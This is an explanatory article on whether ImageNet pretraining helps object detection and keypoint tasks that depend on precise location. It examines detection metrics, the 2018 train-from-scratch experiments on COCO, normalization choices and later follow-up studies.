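# Does ImageNet pretraining help when a task depends on where things are in the image?

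## What ImageNet pretraining is, and how location is scored

ImageNet pretraining teaches a neural network to name what photographs show, using about 1.28 million photographs labelled with 1,000 classes. Engineers then adapt the network to a different vision task, such as drawing a box around every car in a street scene. The practice spread largely because labels for the second task are scarce and expensive. Picking one class for a photograph is quick, but *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) reported that paid workers needed over 22 hours to trace 1,000 object outlines.

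An ImageNet label such as "tabby cat" says what is in the photograph but not where it is. Many tasks that people adapt ImageNet-pretrained networks to are location-sensitive, meaning that the score depends on where things are in the image.

The photographs come from an annual competition that used a subset of ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million images sorted by the nouns in the WordNet dictionary. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines and gave each one a single label. The competition also had tracks with boxes around objects, but standard ImageNet pretraining uses only the class labels.

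### From classifier to detector

Training starts from random weights. For each photograph, the network outputs 1,000 scores, one per class, and an optimiser adjusts every weight so that the correct class would score slightly higher. A typical run goes through the whole dataset about a hundred times.

The network's layers turn the image into increasingly coarse grids of features. These features are numbers that respond to edges and textures in early layers and to parts of objects in later ones. In one widely used early design, a 227 by 227 pixel image becomes a 6 by 6 grid with 256 numbers in each cell. The last layers combine the grid into class scores.

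Only those last scores are specific to ImageNet. To build a detector, engineers remove the 1,000-way output layer and keep the rest as a backbone, which turns an image into features. They then attach a new head, which turns those features into the outputs the target task requires. *Mask R-CNN* (He, Gkioxari and colleagues, 2017) divides the detector used in most of the later experiments into a backbone and a head in this way. The backbone processes the whole image once. For each candidate region, the head then predicts a class, a box and a mask, which marks the object's pixels. With a small change, it also predicts keypoints, such as a person's elbows and ankles.

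The head is new, so it usually starts from random weights whatever happens to the backbone. For the backbone there are three options:

- Fine-tuning continues to train the pretrained weights on the target task, often with smaller steps than before so as not to wreck what is already there.
- Freezing leaves the pretrained weights exactly as they were and trains only the head and other added parts.
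- Training from scratch discards the pretrained weights and starts the backbone from random ones too.

Vasconcelos, Birodkar and Dumoulin (2022) compare these three in *Proper Reuse of Image Classification Features Improves Object Detection*. In practice the first two overlap somewhat, because many fine-tuned detectors keep their first few layers frozen.

A network pretrained on ImageNet may do poorly on a new task because of a task gap or a domain gap. The task gap is the difference between what the network predicts in pretraining and what it must predict in the target task, such as a class name versus box coordinates. The domain gap is the difference in how the two sets of images look. Classifying X-rays has a large domain gap and a small task gap, while locating dogs in holiday photographs has a small domain gap and a large task gap. A disappointing result on tumour outlines could come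 from either gap, so it's hard to learn much about location from that result alone.

### The detection datasets

Two collections of ordinary photographs carry most of the evidence.

| Dataset | Training images | Classes | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (classification) | about 1.28 million | 1,000 | one class per image |
| COCO (2017 version) | 118,287 | 80 | a box and an outline for each object, keypoints for people |
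| PASCAL VOC (2007 and 2012 combined) | about 15,000 | 20 | a box for each object, outlines in some images |

COCO has roughly eight times as many images as VOC but more than twenty times as many labelled objects to learn from, because a COCO photograph has about 7 labelled objects on average and a VOC photograph has 2.3.

COCO also deliberately includes cluttered scenes. A web search for "dog" returns large, centred dogs, which Lin and colleagues call iconic images, so they searched for pairs such as "dog + car" and got everyday scenes with objects in the background or half hidden. These photographs still look much more like ImageNet photographs than X-rays or satellite images do. Because the domain gap is small and the task gap is large, COCO is a good dataset for testing whether pretraining helps with location.

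### Scoring a box

Detection benchmarks measure how well a predicted box fits the true one by intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = area that both boxes cover ÷ area that at least one of them covers

If a true box is 100 by 100 pixels and a predicted box of the same size sits 10 pixels too far right and 10 pixels too low, the boxes share a square of 90 by 90, or 8,100 pixels. Together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,100 = 11,900 pixels. The IoU is 8,100 / 11,900, or 0.68.

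The prediction's IoU of 0.68 passes at a threshold of 0.5 but fails at 0.75. A box of this size can be off by up to 18 pixels both horizontally and vertically and still pass at 0.5, but by only 7 pixels at 0.75 and 1 pixel at 0.95. The same error lowers IoU more for small objects. On a 30 by 30 box, a 10-pixel error in each direction gives an IoU of 0.29, which fails at all three thresholds.

IoU scores one box, but a detector outputs a long list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. Average precision (AP) scores the whole list. For one class, the scoring program sorts the boxes from all test images by confidence and goes down the list from the top. A box is a hit if its IoU with a true object reaches the threshold and no earlier box has matched that object. Any other box is a false alarm, including a second box on the same object. At each point in the list, precision is the share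 of boxes so far that are hits, and recall is the share of all true objects found so far. AP is the mean of precision across recall levels from 0 to 1. The precision used at each level is the highest the detector reaches at that recall or above, or zero if it never reaches that recall.

Suppose a test set has three cars and a detector returns four boxes, which in order of confidence are a hit, a false alarm, a hit and a hit. Precision is 1 when the detector finds the first car, 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The best-precision rule raises the 2/3 to 3/4, so AP is about (1 + 0.75 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.83. If the third box has an IoU of 0.68 and the threshold rises above that, the box becomes a false alarm. The detector then finds its second car only with the fourth box, at a precision of 2/4, and misses the remaining car. That one slightly loose box lowers AP to (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.50,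 even though the detector hasn't changed.

Papers usually multiply AP by 100 and average it over classes. AP50 and AP75 are the scores at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75. Plain AP on COCO is the mean over ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The box in the example above, at 0.68, passes four of the ten. The benchmark survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) describes this protocol, which also applies to masks, with the mask's pixels in place of the box. PASCAL VOC results usually use only the 0.5 threshold and call the score mAP, so a VOC score of 80 and a COCO score of 40 are not on the same scale.

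Real systems score lower at the strict thresholds. In the Mask R-CNN paper, He and colleagues measured 55.2 mask AP50 on COCO for a version with a 50-layer backbone, and 35.3 AP75. The score fell by about 20 points when the masks had to fit more tightly.

AP still mixes several abilities. A detector can gain AP because its boxes are tighter, because it confuses fewer cats with dogs, or because its confidence scores rank the boxes better. Researchers usually separate these by comparing the change in AP50 with the change in AP75, which is a rough test. If pretraining raises AP50 but not AP75, it probably helps the network recognise objects more than it helps locate them.

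### Scoring a keypoint

A point has no area, so keypoint AP needs a different measure of fit. It uses object keypoint similarity (OKS), which Ronchi and Perona (2017), in *Benchmarking and Error Diagnosis in Multi-Instance Pose Estimation*, write out in full. Each predicted point gets a similarity of

exp(−d² / 2s²k²)

where d is its distance from the true point, s grows with the size of the person in the image, and k is a tolerance for that body part. The tolerances come from 5,000 images that several people annotated, so a part that humans place less consistently gets more slack. If s times k comes to 10 pixels, an error of 5 pixels scores 0.88, one of 10 pixels scores 0.61 and one of 20 pixels scores 0.14. OKS is the average over the person's labelled keypoints, and from there the procedure is the same as for boxes, with OKS thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

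Keypoint AP measures more than fine placement. Ronchi and Perona analyzed the errors of the two best systems from the 2016 COCO contest and found that small jitters around the right spot were the most frequent error but lowered AP only a little. Misses, where the predicted point was not near any body part, lowered AP by about 15% at a threshold of 0.75.

### Three ways to depend on layout

To predict boxes or keypoints, a model must find the exact position of an object or its parts. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, describes detection as finding where the instances of a class are, and segmentation as finding which class each pixel belongs to. This kind of segmentation, called semantic segmentation, does not separate one sheep from the next. Instance segmentation, the task that Mask R-CNN was built for, combines detection and semantic segmentation.

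Per-pixel scores can change little with errors at the edges when objects are large. If a network labels a 100 by 100 pixel square but extends 2 pixels too far on every side, the IoU is still 0.92. Most of the score comes from getting the interior right, which depends largely on recognition.

Some tasks depend on relations, such as how many objects there are, how far away one is, or which way it faces. Standard box, mask and keypoint AP measure none of these directly, and a network may not need to locate objects to predict them. Everingham and colleagues note that regression methods, which predict a number straight from the image, can count objects well without detecting any. A network might therefore count well but draw loose boxes, or place every box perfectly but fail to estimate distance, so evidence about one of these abilities is only weak evidence about the others.

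### How pretraining became the default

Object detectors trained without pretraining existed from the early 1990s. The shift to pretraining came with R-CNN, introduced in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013). R-CNN took about 2,000 candidate regions from each image, warped each one to a fixed size, and ran it through a network pretrained on ImageNet's class labels. For VOC, Girshick and colleagues replaced the 1,000-way output layer with a 21-way layer (20 classes plus background) and fine-tuned the network at a tenth of the original learning rate. They described this as adapting to a new task (detection) and a new domain (warped regions), which correspond to the two gaps above.

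R-CNN reached about 54 mAP on VOC 2010, against 33 for a well-known detector built on hand-designed features. That jump made the recipe famous, but it doesn't show how much pretraining contributed, because almost everything else about the two systems differed. In a cleaner comparison, fine-tuning added 8 points over using the pretrained features unchanged. There was no control in which the same network was trained from scratch.

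*Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (Agrawal, Girshick and Malik, 2014) compared R-CNN trained from scratch with R-CNN pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. With about 13,000 labelled boxes from VOC 2007, R-CNN scored 40.7 mAP from scratch and 54.1 after fine-tuning. With about 37,000 boxes, the scores were 52.3 and 59.2. Nearly tripling the data roughly halved the gap and brought the network trained from scratch to 88% of the fine-tuned score, which people later rounded to about 90%. Two data sizes are too few to show whether the gap would eventually close.

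In *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016) called pretraining followed by fine-tuning the de facto standard for a wide range of vision problems. On VOC 2007 detection, they reported 58.3 mAP with ImageNet pretraining and 41.3 from random weights, a gap of 17 points. They also found that the details of ImageNet mattered less than people assumed, since merging its 1,000 classes into 127 coarse ones reduced performance by less than 3 points.

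All of these VOC scores use the loose 0.5 threshold, on a dataset with few objects. They show that a classifier's weights help a lot in finding roughly where a known kind of object is when labels are scarce. They don't cover the setting with plenty of labels and a stricter threshold, where *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) found that detectors trained from scratch catch up.

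Agrawal and colleagues took the 6 by 6 grid of features from their network and kept only the largest value of each feature, discarding where in the grid it occurred. Image classification on VOC fell only slightly, from 65.6 to 62.5 mAP, while detection fell from 47.6 to 25.4. Because a network can classify images well with almost no use of position, there was reason to doubt that training it to classify would help with tasks that depend on position.

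## The 2018 experiment: detectors trained from scratch catch up

In the VOC experiments, pretrained detectors beat detectors trained from scratch, but the gap shrank as researchers added labelled boxes. COCO has far more labelled boxes, so it was a good test of whether the gap would close. Kaiming He and colleagues trained the same detector on COCO from ImageNet weights and from random weights, and continued both runs well past the usual stopping point. At that point, the detector trained from scratch was 3.5 AP behind, but it had caught up after three times as much training.

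### One detector, two changes

He and colleagues deliberately chose a detector not designed for training from scratch. They used Mask R-CNN from Detectron, Facebook's open-source detection code, with a backbone of 50 or 101 layers from the ResNet family. A feature pyramid network (FPN) combines the backbone's coarse and fine grids so that the head can find both large and small objects. They trained on the full COCO training set and measured AP on the 5,000 images in its 2017 validation set.

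The hyperparameters (settings chosen by hand) also came from Detectron. The learning rate (the size of each weight update) started at 0.02. Each update used 16 images, two on each of eight GPUs, and the only augmentation was to flip some training images horizontally. Detectron's developers had picked these values because they worked well for fine-tuning. They probably favour the pretrained side, if either, so a tie under these settings is more convincing than one where each side is tuned separately.

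Kaiming He and colleagues changed the normalization layers and the length of training. They applied the new normalization to the pretrained detectors too, which mattered a good deal for the comparison.

### Why batch normalization gets in the way

Deep networks are hard to train if the numbers inside them drift to very large or very small values, so most designs include layers that rescale the features. The standard method is batch normalization. Each cell of a feature grid holds many numbers, called channels. For each channel, a batch normalization layer computes

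y = γ (x − μ) / σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that channel over all positions in all images of the current batch, and γ and β are learned. After training, the layer uses stored averages of μ and σ instead.

μ and σ are only estimates, and they get worse as the batch shrinks. An ImageNet classifier processes small images, so 32 of them fit on one GPU. A detector needs much larger images to find small objects, so only one or two fit. With two images, the features of a beach photograph depend heavily on whether the other image is a dark kitchen. In *Group Normalization*, Wu and He (2018) found that a ResNet-50 with batch normalization misclassified 23.6% of ImageNet images when trained with 32 images per GPU and 34.7% when trained with 2.

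Fine-tuning avoids this problem. Engineers keep the μ and σ stored during pretraining and never update them, so each normalization layer becomes a fixed scaling and shift. When Wu and He let batch normalization run during fine-tuning with two images per GPU, the detector lost about 6 AP. A detector with random weights has no useful statistics to freeze, so it has to accept lower accuracy or normalize some other way. People who tried to train detectors from scratch with the usual layers could easily conclude that pretraining was indispensable, when the problem was their normalization.

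He and colleagues tried two replacements:

- Group normalization computes μ and σ within a single image, over groups of channels. With 256 channels and the default of 32 groups, each group has 8 channels. The other images in the batch make no difference, and in Wu and He's ImageNet test the error was 24.1% with 2 images per GPU, the same as with 32.
- Synchronized batch normalization keeps the original formula but pools the statistics across GPUs. Eight GPUs with two images each give a batch of 16. Peng, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *MegDet*, had used this method to train detectors on batches of up to 256 images, and won the COCO detection contest that year.

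*Towards Stabilizing Batch Statistics in Backward Propagation of Batch Normalization* (2020) tested the point directly by training Mask R-CNN from scratch on a 2× schedule. The model reached 30.4 AP with ordinary batch normalization over 2 images and 34.8 with statistics synchronized over 16. Both runs made the same number of weight updates, each computed from 16 images. Longer training does not seem to make up for bad normalization. In *Rethinking Training from Scratch for Object Detection* (2021), Li, Zhang and Zhang trained with ordinary batch normalization on a 4× schedule and reached only 36.1 AP.

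Normalization also affects pretrained detectors. In Wu and He's experiments, a pretrained ResNet-50 detector on a 2× schedule scored 38.6 AP with frozen batch normalization and 40.3 with group normalization throughout. If He and colleagues had given group normalization only to the detector trained from scratch, and compared it with the frozen baseline that most people were using, training from scratch would have appeared to beat pretraining by more than 2 AP, mostly because of the normalization.

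### Training for longer

The other change was the training schedule. Detectron's standard fine-tuning schedules were 1× (90,000 iterations) and 2× (180,000 iterations). He and colleagues trained on every schedule from 2× to 6×.

Each schedule needs its own run, or at least its own final phase, because AP climbs slowly while the learning rate is high and then jumps when it drops. However long the run was, He and colleagues cut the rate tenfold 60,000 iterations before the end and tenfold again 20,000 before the end, so all the extra training took place at the high rate. They found longer training at the high rate useful, while longer training at the low rates often led to overfitting, in which a network fits its training images better and new images worse.

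These are the box AP scores with group normalization:

| Backbone and starting weights | 2× | 3× | 4× | 5× | 6× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, from scratch | 36.8 | 39.5 | 40.6 | 40.7 | 41.3 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained | 40.3 | 40.8 | 40.9 | 40.9 | 41.1 |
| ResNet-101, from scratch | 38.2 | 41.0 | 41.8 | 42.2 | 42.7 |
| ResNet-101, pretrained | 41.8 | 42.3 | 42.3 | 41.9 | 42.2 |

At 2×, the pretrained detector leads by about 3.5 AP, which is a large difference in this field, but the gap mostly reflects how far each detector is from convergence, the point where more training stops helping. With ResNet-50, tripling the schedule adds only 0.8 AP to the pretrained detector, which has nearly finished learning at 2×, and 4.5 AP to the detector trained from scratch. A reader who looked only at the 2× column could mistake the gap for the value of pretraining, because both detectors have the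 same architecture, data, settings and number of iterations.

A comparison at 3× is less misleading, but the schedule is still too short. Wu and He had run this comparison some months earlier, when they trained Mask R-CNN from scratch for 270,000 iterations to demonstrate group normalization. Their scores of 39.5 and 41.0 are the same as those in the 3× column. They described these as competitive with pretrained results, though their own pretrained detectors scored 1.3 AP higher on the same schedule. The 2018 paper's main addition was longer training.

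With synchronized batch normalization and ResNet-50, the detector trained from scratch scored 39.3 AP on the 6× schedule, and the pretrained one scored 39.0. Both scores are about 2 AP below those with group normalization, so the normalization method mattered far more than the starting weights.

Li and colleagues repeated the 6× runs from scratch in a different codebase and got 41.1 AP with group normalization and 39.6 with synchronized batch normalization, both within 0.3 AP of the original scores. This is good evidence that a standard detector can reach this level from random weights. It is weaker evidence that pretrained and from-scratch detectors perform equally well, because their pretrained detector, which scored 39.2, used a different normalization setup and a shorter 2× schedule.

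### Is the longer schedule fair?

He and colleagues gave the detector trained from scratch three times as much training on COCO as the pretrained one, which invites the objection that the comparison is unfair. They answer that the pretrained detector had already trained extensively on ImageNet, which people tend not to count.

ImageNet pretraining typically takes 100 epochs, or passes through the dataset. With 1.28 million images, that makes 128 million image views. Fine-tuning on a 2× schedule adds about 24 epochs of COCO, or 2.8 million views. A detector trained from scratch on a 6× schedule gets about 72 epochs of COCO, or 8.5 million views, which is about a fifteenth of the pretrained detector's total.

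The number of images is a crude measure of training data, because a COCO image is much larger than an ImageNet image and has more objects in it. He and colleagues therefore also counted labelled objects and pixels. They counted one object per ImageNet image and about 7 per COCO image. They took ImageNet images as 224 by 224 pixels and COCO images as 800 by 1333, so one COCO image has as many pixels as about 21 ImageNet images. The totals are as follows.

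| Seen during all training | Pretraining plus 2× fine-tuning | 6× from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 131 million | 8.5 million |
| Labelled objects | about 148 million | about 60 million |
| Pixels | 9.4 trillion | 9.1 trillion |

Only the pixel counts are about equal with and without pretraining. He and colleagues suggest that a detector needs a certain total amount of training, arguably best measured in pixels, and that either ImageNet or COCO can provide it. Some of what a network learns in pretraining is generic, such as how to detect edges and textures, and it can learn that from COCO photographs too.

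The pixel match is only a rough comparison. 800 by 1333 is an upper limit, and a typical COCO photograph of 640 by 480 pixels is enlarged to 1067 by 800, which is a fifth smaller than that limit. Enlarging a photograph also adds no new detail, and the pixel count doesn't reflect how much more detailed COCO's labels are. Still, the table is enough to answer the objection, because the detector trained from scratch was not trained on more data than the pretrained one by any of the three counts.

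The comparison is similar for computing time. On a machine with eight consumer GPUs, Li and colleagues put ImageNet pretraining at about 9 days and a 2× fine-tuning run at about 1 more day. The 6× runs from scratch took between 2.4 and 3.8 days. Training from scratch therefore takes less time than pretraining and fine-tuning together, but more than fine-tuning alone when the pretrained weights can be downloaded. Weights for standard backbones are nearly always available, which is why He and colleagues expected people to keep using them.

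### Other detectors and stronger training

A tie with two similar backbones might be a coincidence, so He and colleagues repeated the comparison in several other settings.

"Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training" first added scale augmentation, which randomly resizes each training image so that its shorter side is between 640 and 800 pixels. More varied images take longer to learn from, so it lengthened the training schedules to 9× for the detector trained from scratch and 6× for the pretrained one. The two detectors again performed about equally well.

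Next they added Cascade R-CNN, which attaches two extra stages to the detector to place its boxes more accurately. To save time, they trained the from-scratch version without the cascade until the last 270,000 iterations. The pretrained and from-scratch scores stayed similar. Finally, they averaged predictions over several resized copies of each test image, which raised both scores and left training from scratch slightly ahead.

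The largest model used a ResNeXt-152 backbone, which needs about four times as much computation as ResNet-101. It scored slightly higher from scratch than with pretraining, in both box AP (50.9 versus 50.3) and mask AP (43.2 versus 42.5), even though a network this large might be expected to overfit without pretraining.

| Detector | Score | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, cascade, training and test augmentation | mask AP | 41.6 | 40.9 |
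| ResNet-101, cascade, training and test augmentation | mask AP | 42.5 | 41.9 |
| ResNeXt-152, cascade, training and test augmentation | box AP | 50.9 | 50.3 |
| Faster R-CNN with VGG-16 | box AP | 35.2 | 35.6 |

He and colleagues entered the ResNeXt-152 model trained from scratch in the 2018 COCO contest, where it scored 51.3 on hidden test images. They described this as level with the 2017 winners, whose score they gave as 50.5. Peng and colleagues gave 52.5 for their winning entry. By that figure, the model trained without ImageNet was 1.2 points behind, but still close to the best detectors in the world.

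The VGG-16 row tests whether the result depends on group normalization. VGG-16 is an older, shallower backbone with no normalization layers, used here in Faster R-CNN, the predecessor of Mask R-CNN without the mask output. Training from scratch still worked, provided that the random starting weights had the right scale. Each layer of a deep network multiplies the previous layer's output by its own weights, so weights that are slightly too large or too small on average make the signal explode or die out over many layers. He and colleagues prevented this by drawing the weights from a distribution with a suitable variance.

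Both VGG-16 detectors converged slowly. The pretrained one peaked after a 9× schedule and the one trained from scratch after an 11× schedule. This is the only row in which the pretrained detector scored higher, by 0.4 AP.

### Earlier detectors trained from scratch

Two modern detectors had worked without ImageNet before He and colleagues' experiment. Both used special architectures, which suggested to many readers that a special architecture was necessary.

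In *DSOD*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2017) first tried existing detectors on VOC. Faster R-CNN and R-FCN, which propose regions that may contain objects and then classify each one, did not converge from random weights with any of the backbones they tried. SSD, which skips the proposal step, did converge, but reached only 69.6 mAP with VGG-16, compared with 75.8 after fine-tuning pretrained weights. Shen and colleagues conjectured that cropping features for each proposed region prevents the training signal from flowing smoothly back into the backbone. Pretrained weights would hide this problem because the backbone is already good.

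DSOD therefore builds on SSD and adds dense connections, which feed each layer the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. These connections give the early layers a more direct path to the training signal. DSOD scored 77.7 mAP on VOC 2007, slightly above the 77.2 of an improved, pretrained SSD. On COCO, DSOD scored 29.3 AP and the same SSD scored 25.1.

Mask R-CNN also proposes regions, so the 2018 results show that the proposal step is not the obstacle Shen and colleagues thought it was. Poor normalization probably caused some of their failures. It can't explain the failure with VGG-16, which has no normalization layers by default and which He and colleagues later trained successfully in Faster R-CNN. The two groups used different rules for scaling the random weights, different datasets and very different amounts of training, and no experiment separates the effects of these differences.

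*CornerNet* (2018), by Law and Deng, describes a detector that finds each box as a pair of corners. Its backbone is an hourglass network, originally designed for human pose estimation, which shrinks the feature grid and then enlarges it to recover detail. Trained from random weights, the detector reached 40.6 AP on COCO, or 42.2 with test images at several scales. When Law and Deng replaced the hourglass with a ResNet-101 and FPN, also trained from scratch, AP fell from 38.4 to 30.2. This drop is not strong evidence that ordinary backbones do badly without pretraining, because they used only the last output of the FPN, in a detector built around the hourglass. The same type of backbone reached 42.7 from scratch inside Mask R-CNN.

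The final version of CornerNet also trained for more than 200 epochs of COCO (500,000 iterations of 49 images each), nearly three times as long as the 6× schedule. Some of its success from scratch may be due to the long training rather than to its architecture.

Neither system came with a proper test of pretraining. A specialised detector trained from scratch can beat an ordinary pretrained one because its architecture is better, so isolating the effect of the starting weights requires training the same detector both ways. Law and Deng did not report a pretrained CornerNet. Shen and colleagues ran one such test, with a small version of DSOD on VOC 2007, and got 70.7 mAP from scratch and 70.3 with pretraining. He and colleagues overlooked this result when they wrote that the earlier papers had "reported no evidence" that detectors could do equally well without pretraining. However, the result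 came from only one pair of runs, with a network about 7 points weaker than the full DSOD, and Shen and colleagues left a thorough study to future work.

### How firm is the tie?

At their best schedules, the detectors trained from scratch lead by 0.2 AP with ResNet-50 and 0.4 with ResNet-101. Differences this small could come from chance. Two runs that differ only in their random seed, which determines things like the order of the images, end with slightly different scores. He and colleagues did not report repeated runs, so we don't know how much the scores in their experiments vary by chance.

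*Order Matters* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of the variation between runs. It reports standard deviations between 0.06 and 0.15 AP for a different family of detectors trained on COCO with three seeds. If Mask R-CNN varies by a similar amount, two runs of an identical setup would differ by more than about 0.2 to 0.4 AP one time in twenty. Chance could then easily explain the ResNet-50 lead, while the ResNet-101 lead would be borderline.

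Some networks' scores vary much more between runs. *LUMA* (2026), a benchmark of segmentation models, includes repeated runs on COCO panoptic segmentation, a task that combines semantic and instance segmentation and is scored on its own 100-point scale. The standard deviation was about 0.14 points for most models but 0.89 for one, so it would be risky to assume that Mask R-CNN is stable.

The choice of test images adds further uncertainty. *Optimal Correction Cost for Object Detection Evaluation* (2022) drew 100 random samples from COCO's validation set and found that the AP ranges of different detectors overlapped, so their ranking could change from one sample to the next. Each sample had only 30% as many images as the full set, which makes scores vary nearly twice as much as they would on full-size samples. Since He and colleagues tested both detectors on the same images, an unusually hard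 set would probably have lowered both scores. This uncertainty is a reason to distrust a lead of 0.2 AP, but not to suspect that the tied detectors really differ by several points.

Their method of selecting results is also flawed. For the main comparison, they took each detector's best score from the five schedules, choosing it on the same validation images they used for the final score. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be slightly too high. Here the bias probably favors the pretrained detectors, because their scores are almost flat from 3× onwards and the highest is partly a matter of luck, while the scores from scratch keep rising with longer training. The contest result on hidden images doesn't settle the matter, because He and colleagues reported it only for the model trained from scratch.

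It's also unclear whether 6× was long enough. From 5× to 6×, the detectors trained from scratch still gained 0.6 AP with ResNet-50 and 0.5 with ResNet-101. Some of that gain may be noise, but neither curve had clearly levelled off.

*Advancing computer vision research with new Detectron2 Mask R-CNN baselines* (2021), a Facebook AI follow-up that Girshick co-wrote, used much longer schedules, up to about 400 epochs, and much stronger random resizing. With this recipe, a ResNet-50 Mask R-CNN reached 46.7 AP from ImageNet weights and 47.4 from random ones, so pretraining still gave no advantage. Both scores are more than 5 AP above the best ResNet-50 scores in the 2018 table, which shows that the earlier detectors were well short of what the architecture could do.

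The 2018 experiments inherited their weight decay value of 0.0001 from Detectron. Weight decay pulls weights towards zero to limit overfitting. In the follow-up post, Facebook AI reported that a detector trained from scratch for 144 epochs reached 43.7 AP with this value and 45.2 with a lighter one. The 2018 settings may therefore have held back training from scratch, as He and colleagues supposed. The post doesn't include the same comparison for a pretrained detector, which might have gained just as much from the lighter value.

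The results are strong evidence against a large benefit from pretraining, but only weak evidence that training from scratch is slightly better. In every full-COCO comparison that He and colleagues ran to convergence, across four backbones and three normalization settings (including none), the final scores were within 1 AP of each other. With ImageNet pretraining, the detector reached a good score in about a third of the COCO iterations it needed from scratch. These findings apply to datasets with as many labels as COCO, since pretraining was clearly better with only a few thousand images. They also concern overall AP, which combines recognition with placement, and training from scratch did better at the strict overlap threshold of 0.75.

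## Tests on tasks that demand precise location

Training from scratch did better than pretraining at the 0.75 threshold, and He and colleagues took this as evidence of a more general rule about location. They write in the introduction that ImageNet pretraining "shows no benefit" on tasks and metrics that are more sensitive to precise placement. In the discussion, they write that it "helps less" if the target task depends more on localization than on classification.

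Saying that pretraining has "no benefit" for location-sensitive tasks is different from saying that it "helps less" with them. "No benefit" means that pretrained and from-scratch networks end up equally good at such a task. On full COCO they also tie on the loose AP50 metric, so a tie on a strict metric doesn't show that location has anything to do with the result. "Helps less" means that pretraining adds less on a task that depends on position than on a comparable task that depends on recognition, which can be true even when it helps with both.

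He and colleagues explain both by the task gap. They argue that a detector has to learn to place its boxes mainly from the target dataset, whatever its starting weights. They therefore did not expect pretraining to help Cascade R-CNN, which has extra stages for refining boxes.

### Boxes and masks

For each backbone, He and colleagues compared the best detector trained from scratch with the best pretrained one on six metrics. The table shows how many points higher the detector trained from scratch scored.

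| Backbone | Box AP | Box AP50 | Box AP75 | Mask AP | Mask AP50 | Mask AP75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The box scores fit the claim. Training from scratch has almost no lead at the loose threshold (0.5) and leads by about 1 point at the strict one (0.75). A detector that only became better at recognising objects would probably gain fewer points at 0.75 than at 0.5, because its score there is lower to start with (the pretrained ResNet-50 has an AP75 of 44.6 and an AP50 of 61.7). The larger gain at 0.75 therefore suggests that training from scratch produces tighter boxes.

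However, the lead at 0.75 doesn't fit well with the lead in plain AP. For ResNet-50, a mean lead of 0.2 over ten thresholds adds up to 2.0 points, and the thresholds at 0.5 and 0.75 account for 1.1 of them. The other eight average a lead of only about 0.1, or about 0.25 at most if all the rounding went the same way. Tighter boxes should also do better at 0.70 and 0.80, so part of the 1.0-point lead at 0.75 is probably luck. For ResNet-101, the other eight average about 0.4, which is more consistent with a real but smaller effect.

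The masks don't show this pattern. At 0.75, the lead in mask AP is 0.2 with one backbone and 0.0 with the other, in both cases smaller than at 0.5. If training from scratch made a network better at locating things, one would expect some sign of it in the outlines. It's possibly absent because Mask R-CNN predicts each mask on a coarse 28 by 28 grid and then stretches it to the size of the object, which limits how precise any mask can be. Even so, the masks don't support the claim, and the only supporting evidence from detection is box AP75 in two pairs of single runs.

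### Keypoints

In the other 2018 test, on human keypoints, a ResNet-50 Mask R-CNN trained on the 2× schedule reached 65.6 keypoint AP from scratch and 65.5 with pretraining. On the same schedule, the box detector trained from scratch was still 3.5 AP behind the pretrained one. Because keypoints need finer placement than boxes, He and colleagues concluded that ImageNet weights help little with fine placement.

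The two tasks also differ in other ways that could explain the quick catch-up. COCO has keypoints for only one category, people, while the box detector must distinguish 80. If ImageNet weights help mainly with learning categories, they will help little when there is only one, however strict the metric is. The number of passes over the training images probably differs too. Only about half of COCO's training images contain labelled keypoints, so if training skips the others, a 2× schedule covers the labelled images about 50 times instead of 24.

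Later keypoint networks did benefit from pretraining. *Deep High-Resolution Representation Learning for Human Pose Estimation* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) introduced HRNet, which keeps a fine grid of features throughout instead of shrinking it and enlarging it again. A separate detector finds each person first, so HRNet only has to place the points inside the crop. This makes it a purer test of placement than Mask R-CNN, which does both jobs. After 210 epochs on COCO, the scores were as follows.

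| HRNet-W32 | Keypoint AP | AP50 | AP75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 73.4 | 89.5 | 80.7 |
| ImageNet-pretrained | 74.4 | 90.5 | 81.9 |

Pretraining adds 1.0 at the loose threshold and 1.2 at the strict one. By the 2018 reasoning, the gain should have been smaller at the strict threshold than at the loose one.

The network trained from scratch may have needed more than 210 epochs. In *Learning Heatmap-Style Jigsaw Puzzles Provides Good Pretraining for 2D Human Pose Estimation*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) trained it for 450 epochs, which raised its score from 72.9 to 73.4, still 1.0 below the pretrained network. Despite several attempts, they could not reproduce the 73.4 that Sun and colleagues had reported from scratch after 210 epochs, so scores from different groups can differ by half a point. Their score for the pretrained HRNet is exactly the one Sun and colleagues published.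 If they copied it, the true gap after 450 epochs may be closer to half a point. With a simpler ResNet-50 keypoint network, they measured 69.1 AP from scratch and 70.4 with ImageNet pretraining, using a standard schedule. They did not report results for a longer one.

Zhang and colleagues also tried pretraining on a task about location. They cut each picture of a person from COCO into 36 patches, shuffled them, and trained HRNet to mark where each patch had gone. The network produced a heatmap for each patch, as it later did for elbows and knees. This pretraining used no human keypoint labels and no ImageNet images, and led to 74.5 AP, about the same as ImageNet pretraining.

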